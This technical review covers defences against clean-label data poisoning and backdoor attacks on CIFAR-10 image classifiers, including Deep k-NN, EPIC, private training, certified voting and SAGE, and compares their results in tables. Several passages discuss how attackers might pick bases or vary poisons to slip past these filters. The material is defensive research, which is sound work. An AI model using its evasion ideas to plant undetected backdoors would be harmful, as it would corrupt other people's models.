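A victim can filter suspicious pictures out of the training set, or train in a way that limits the influence of any small group of pictures. Filters discard some clean pictures along with the poisons, and limiting influence makes the network less accurate, so a defence should be judged on both the attack success rate and the accuracy that remains. A base picture with a large gradient makes a stronger poison, but it may also be easier for the victim to detect.

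### Neighbours with other labels

Feature collision puts a picture labelled "frog" among the airplanes in feature space. To catch such pictures, the filter proposed in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) finds each training picture's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among them.

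With five poisons and k = 11, a poison has at most four other poisons among its 11 neighbours. If the other seven are airplanes, they outvote the poisons. The defender doesn't need to know the number of poisons, only to choose a large enough k. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of pictures per class.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. It also removed all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after filtering.

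The vote fails when the poisons are numerous enough to win it. De Gaspari and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on 50 pictures per class and let poisons make up 14% of the data. That is roughly 70 poisons, more than all the clean pictures of the target's class. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, here against a ResNet-18:

| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching | Accuracy |
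|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% with clean data |
| Deep k-NN | 16% | 96% | 48% | 87% to 89% |
| Spectral signatures | 4% | 74% | 74% | 65% to 84% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73% to 74% |
| Characteristic vectors | 1% | 6% | 3% | 89% |

The last row is the paper's own method. For each image, it computes the mean and variance of the network's activations at many layers, and removes the image if these statistics are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. This can expose an attack in earlier layers even when the final features look normal. The method needs a pretrained feature extractor, so it doesn't yet cover training from scratch.

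### Unusual directions and clusters

The spectral signatures filter, from 2018, finds the direction in which a class's feature vectors vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering divides each class's feature vectors into two groups and removes the smaller one. Both methods rely on the poisons sharing a trait, such as a trigger, that separates them from the rest of their class.

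These defences also have some effect on poisons without a trigger. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested them against gradient matching, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and victims trained from scratch. Spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 93%. Activation clustering cut them to 11% and 91%. The much worse results for spectral signatures in the table come from tests with a far larger share of poisons, and De Gaspari and colleagues note that the filter discards more of the data as that share grows.

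### Only some poisons do the work

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman also asked how many of the 500 poisons an attack needs. They call a set of poisons effective if the attack succeeds with that set alone and fails without it. They couldn't test every combination of 500 pictures, so they tried some and estimated that about 8% of the poisons were effective when the victim trained from scratch and about 90% when the victim retrained only the last layer.

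Their explanation is that a poison has to imitate the gradient of the mislabelled target, and most randomly chosen bases can't get close enough within the perturbation bound. With a frozen extractor, the gradient has far fewer dimensions, so most bases can get close enough. De Gaspari and colleagues similarly found that, with a frozen extractor, almost all gradient-matching poisons worked but many feature-collision poisons did not. The failed poisons looked like ordinary pictures of the base class, while the working ones lay among the target's class.

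If only 40 of 500 random bases make an attack succeed, an attacker who could identify such bases in advance might need only a tenth as many poisoned samples. Peery's thesis gives this some support, because 50 well-aligned bases succeeded in its experiments where 50 random ones failed.

#### Looking for isolated gradients

The same observation led to a defence called EPIC. Each effective poison starts from a different base and moves towards the target's gradient along its own path. During training, its gradient therefore becomes unlike those of its class and of the other effective poisons. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups with similar gradients.

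After some ordinary training, EPIC repeatedly looks for isolated pictures. For each class, it chooses a set S of representatives, called medoids, to minimise

> Σᵢ min over j in S of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖,

where gᵢ is the gradient of picture i. Every picture then joins its nearest medoid, and EPIC removes any medoid that no other picture has joined. If six gradients lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 9 on a line, three medoids will include the one at 9. It attracts no others, so EPIC drops it. To save time, the method uses an approximation of the gradients that requires only the last layer.

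In tests by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, the mildest version of EPIC cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 2.3%, with an accuracy of 92.5%. A stronger version cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79% to 12% but lowered accuracy by six points. Against Bullseye Polytope with a frozen feature extractor, EPIC cut the success rate from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy, but the victim had all 50,000 pictures to retrain the last layer. In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests with 500 pictures, EPIC lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and its strongest setting left accuracy at 16%.

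#### What the removals contain

Han and colleagues counted the pictures each defence removes. Against gradient matching at a bound of 8/255, EPIC removed about 19,400 of 50,000 pictures (39%) but only 58 of the 500 poisons (12%), so it caught fewer poisons than deleting the same number of pictures at random would have. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%.

This could mean that the 58 included nearly all the effective poisons. Deep k-NN's results support the same reading, since it removed just 19 poisons and also brought the rate down to 10%. But it removed only 205 pictures in total, and the network's accuracy still dropped from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the training set can't plausibly lower accuracy by five points. Something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs, and it may have weakened the attack too. These counts are therefore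 poor evidence that a few poisons account for all of the attack's success.

### Training that limits each picture's influence

Private training, or DP-SGD, was designed to keep a model from revealing individual training examples. At each step, it shortens any picture's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. If the limit is 1, a hard frog with a gradient of length 10 counts no more than a frog with a gradient of length 1. This should remove much of the advantage of large-gradient bases. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that an attacker who uses several poisons needs more of them against private training.

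Sleeper Agent uses the frogs with the largest gradients, so its results under defences are especially relevant. Souri and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a bound of 16/255:

| Defence | Success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |
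| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Neuron pruning, mildest setting | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 epochs | 59.51% | 64.55% |

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. At test time, STRIP overlays other images on an input and rejects it if the prediction hardly changes, because a trigger tends to determine the prediction even when other images are overlaid. Neuron pruning removes parts of the trained network, and anti-backdoor learning tries to make the network unlearn suspicious examples. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, never identified the backdoored class.

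Private training and activation clustering stopped most of the attack but lowered accuracy by about 22 and 20 points, respectively. In a separate result, EPIC balanced protection and accuracy much better, with 12% attack success and 88% accuracy. Souri and colleagues did not repeat the defence tests with randomly chosen frog images as bases, so the table doesn't show whether choosing bases with large gradients made the poisons easier or harder to stop.

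Another approach is to make poisons during training and teach the network to resist them. In Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's comparison, a medium version of this "adversarial poisoning" cut gradient matching's success rate from 25% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.7%. It took about eight times as long as ordinary training, so they tested it only over 40 epochs. Without a defence, the attack's success rate rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200, so a defence that works in a short run may not work in a longer one.

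### Guarantees against a limited number of poisons

Certified methods guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation, proposed by Levine and Feizi in 2020, splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and combines their predictions by vote. If the split doesn't depend on anything the attacker can alter, each poison can affect only one network.

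Suppose 250 networks, each trained on a separate 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, vote on an airplane, with 150 votes for "airplane" and 60 for "frog". Each poison can turn at most one "airplane" vote into a "frog" vote, which shrinks the lead of 90 by two. The prediction is therefore safe against any 44 poisons. But 500 poisons could reach every network, and training on only 200 pictures makes each network much less accurate.

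Private training also comes with a guarantee, which in its simplest form is that altering one training picture can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.01 and a clean network would mislabel the target 0.1% of the time, 50 poisons can raise this to at most 0.16%, but 500 could raise it to about 14%.

Both guarantees depend on the number of poisons and hold for any choice of bases. An attacker who chooses better bases in order to use fewer poisons may therefore use few enough for a certified method to cover. These guarantees are weakest against attackers who use many mediocre poisons.

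### What human inspectors miss

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the inspection study that Han and colleagues cite. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoned a tenth of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three professional annotators, who judged whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when only the labels were wrong and 11% when the attacker had changed both label and picture. For the five attacks that changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%. Flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would miss 90%, and the annotators flagged 9% of the clean pictures, so they were only slightly better than chance at recognising correctly labelled poisons. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so the result may not apply to larger photographs.

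Automated scores were not reliably better. Five scores were each used to select the 100 cleanest-looking pictures from a class poisoned by Narcissus. Depending on the score, between 0% and 94% of the selected pictures were clean, compared with 90% for a random choice. One score treats a low loss early in training as suspicious, but only 82% of the pictures selected with it were clean, so the Narcissus poisons were unusually common among pictures with a high early loss.

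The study did not compare different bases. Hard bases might be riskier for the attacker here, because a frog that barely looks like a frog may prompt an annotator to question its label. Choosing bases that resemble the trigger, as Wu and colleagues do, should reduce that risk.

### Cleaning data with a few verified examples

Many defences need a reference set of pictures known to be clean, which is hard to assemble if inspectors miss most poisons. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poison among 100 reference pictures cut one detector's catch rate from 99.95% to 3%.

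SAGE, the October 2026 method by Han and colleagues, instead assumes that careful forensic work has identified a few poisons as well as a few clean pictures. By default it uses 22 examples from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. The defender first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100 to place pictures of the same class close together. Each remaining training picture i then gets the score

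> ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·simᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the verified examples, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the feature vectors, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the picture if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean examples. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

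Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed fewer than 1,000 pictures in total. Afterwards, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials, although the doubt about the retraining also applies to this gradient matching result. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons. That attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of four successes in 20 trials.

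SAGE was less effective against triggers. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three attacks that pick hard bases with the method from *Wicked Oddities*, each with 500 poisons:

| Defence | Narcissus | Patch, hard bases | Overlay, hard bases | Wave, hard bases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90% to 95% |
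| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90% to 94% |
| Confusion training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91% to 95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46% to 55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93% to 95% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for unusual signals in every layer. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled pictures so that the network can't learn ordinary features but still learns the poisons. Among the defences that preserve accuracy, SAGE does best against all three attacks with hard bases, but the overlay attack still succeeds almost half the time.

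The method depends on finding two real poisons from the attack. Han and colleagues did not test it with a poison among the verified clean examples. An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, so that the verified ones give little information about the rest. Picking unusual frogs as bases might do this without extra effort, but nobody has measured this.

### Do well-chosen bases stand out?

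In the last table, activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus but had no effect on the patch, overlay and wave attacks. This does not establish that hard bases hide poisons, because the triggers differ as well as the bases. Han and colleagues did not run the same triggers on random frogs, so any of these triggers might get past activation clustering whichever frogs carry it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared hard and random bases under the same defences, using the wave trigger on CIFAR-10. With hard bases, STRIP still failed to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. Throughout fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, the attack remained more successful with hard bases than with random ones, but its success rate was also higher before pruning. Both defences work on the trained network or its inputs, so neither result shows whether a filter would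 find the chosen bases in the training data.

The obvious defence is to discard the pictures with the highest loss. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found that, against gradient matching, this removed a larger share of the clean pictures and failed to eliminate the effective poisons, which could lie inside either class or near the boundary during training. But the attacks they tested used random bases. An attacker who picks the bases that are hardest to classify might be easier to catch this way.

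#### The price of removing hard examples

Discarding hard pictures is likely to lower accuracy substantially, because a network often learns the most from them. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which a network lost almost no accuracy when trained without 20% to 30% of ImageNet, provided that the hard examples were kept. That experiment removed easy pictures, so it did not measure the effect of discarding hard ones.

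Many of the isolated pictures EPIC removes are probably unusual but clean, so its results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by removing such pictures. In the 200-epoch tests against gradient matching, accuracy was 95.0% without a defence, and 92.5%, 89.7% and 87.1% when the number of medoids was 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. The attack's success rate fell only from 2.3% to 0.7% across those three settings, so most of the extra removals added very little protection.

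#### Using the attacker's ranking

A defender could inspect the hardest pictures instead of deleting them. If an attacker poisons the hardest tenth of the frogs, all 500 poisons were in that tenth before alteration, compared with about 50 if the attacker had chosen bases at random. A defender who doesn't know the base class would have to inspect the hardest tenth of every class, or 5,000 pictures, but these would include all the poisons, instead of about a tenth of them with random bases.

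This works only if the ranking still holds after the bases are altered. A network trained on the poisoned data would rank them badly, because it learns to fit the poisons through their triggers. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, such a network's loss on the poisons was no higher than on clean pictures. A network trained on other data, like the one Nguyen and colleagues use to choose bases, might preserve the ranking better. The inspection would also need forensic tools, because the annotators missed so many poisons.

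The attacker could respond by using only some of the hardest frogs and filling the rest of the budget with ordinary ones, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Against EPIC, the attacker would instead need bases whose poisons have similar gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that picking frogs that look alike won't achieve this, because small differences between bases can make their gradients point in different directions. They leave open whether a more deliberate choice of bases could achieve it.
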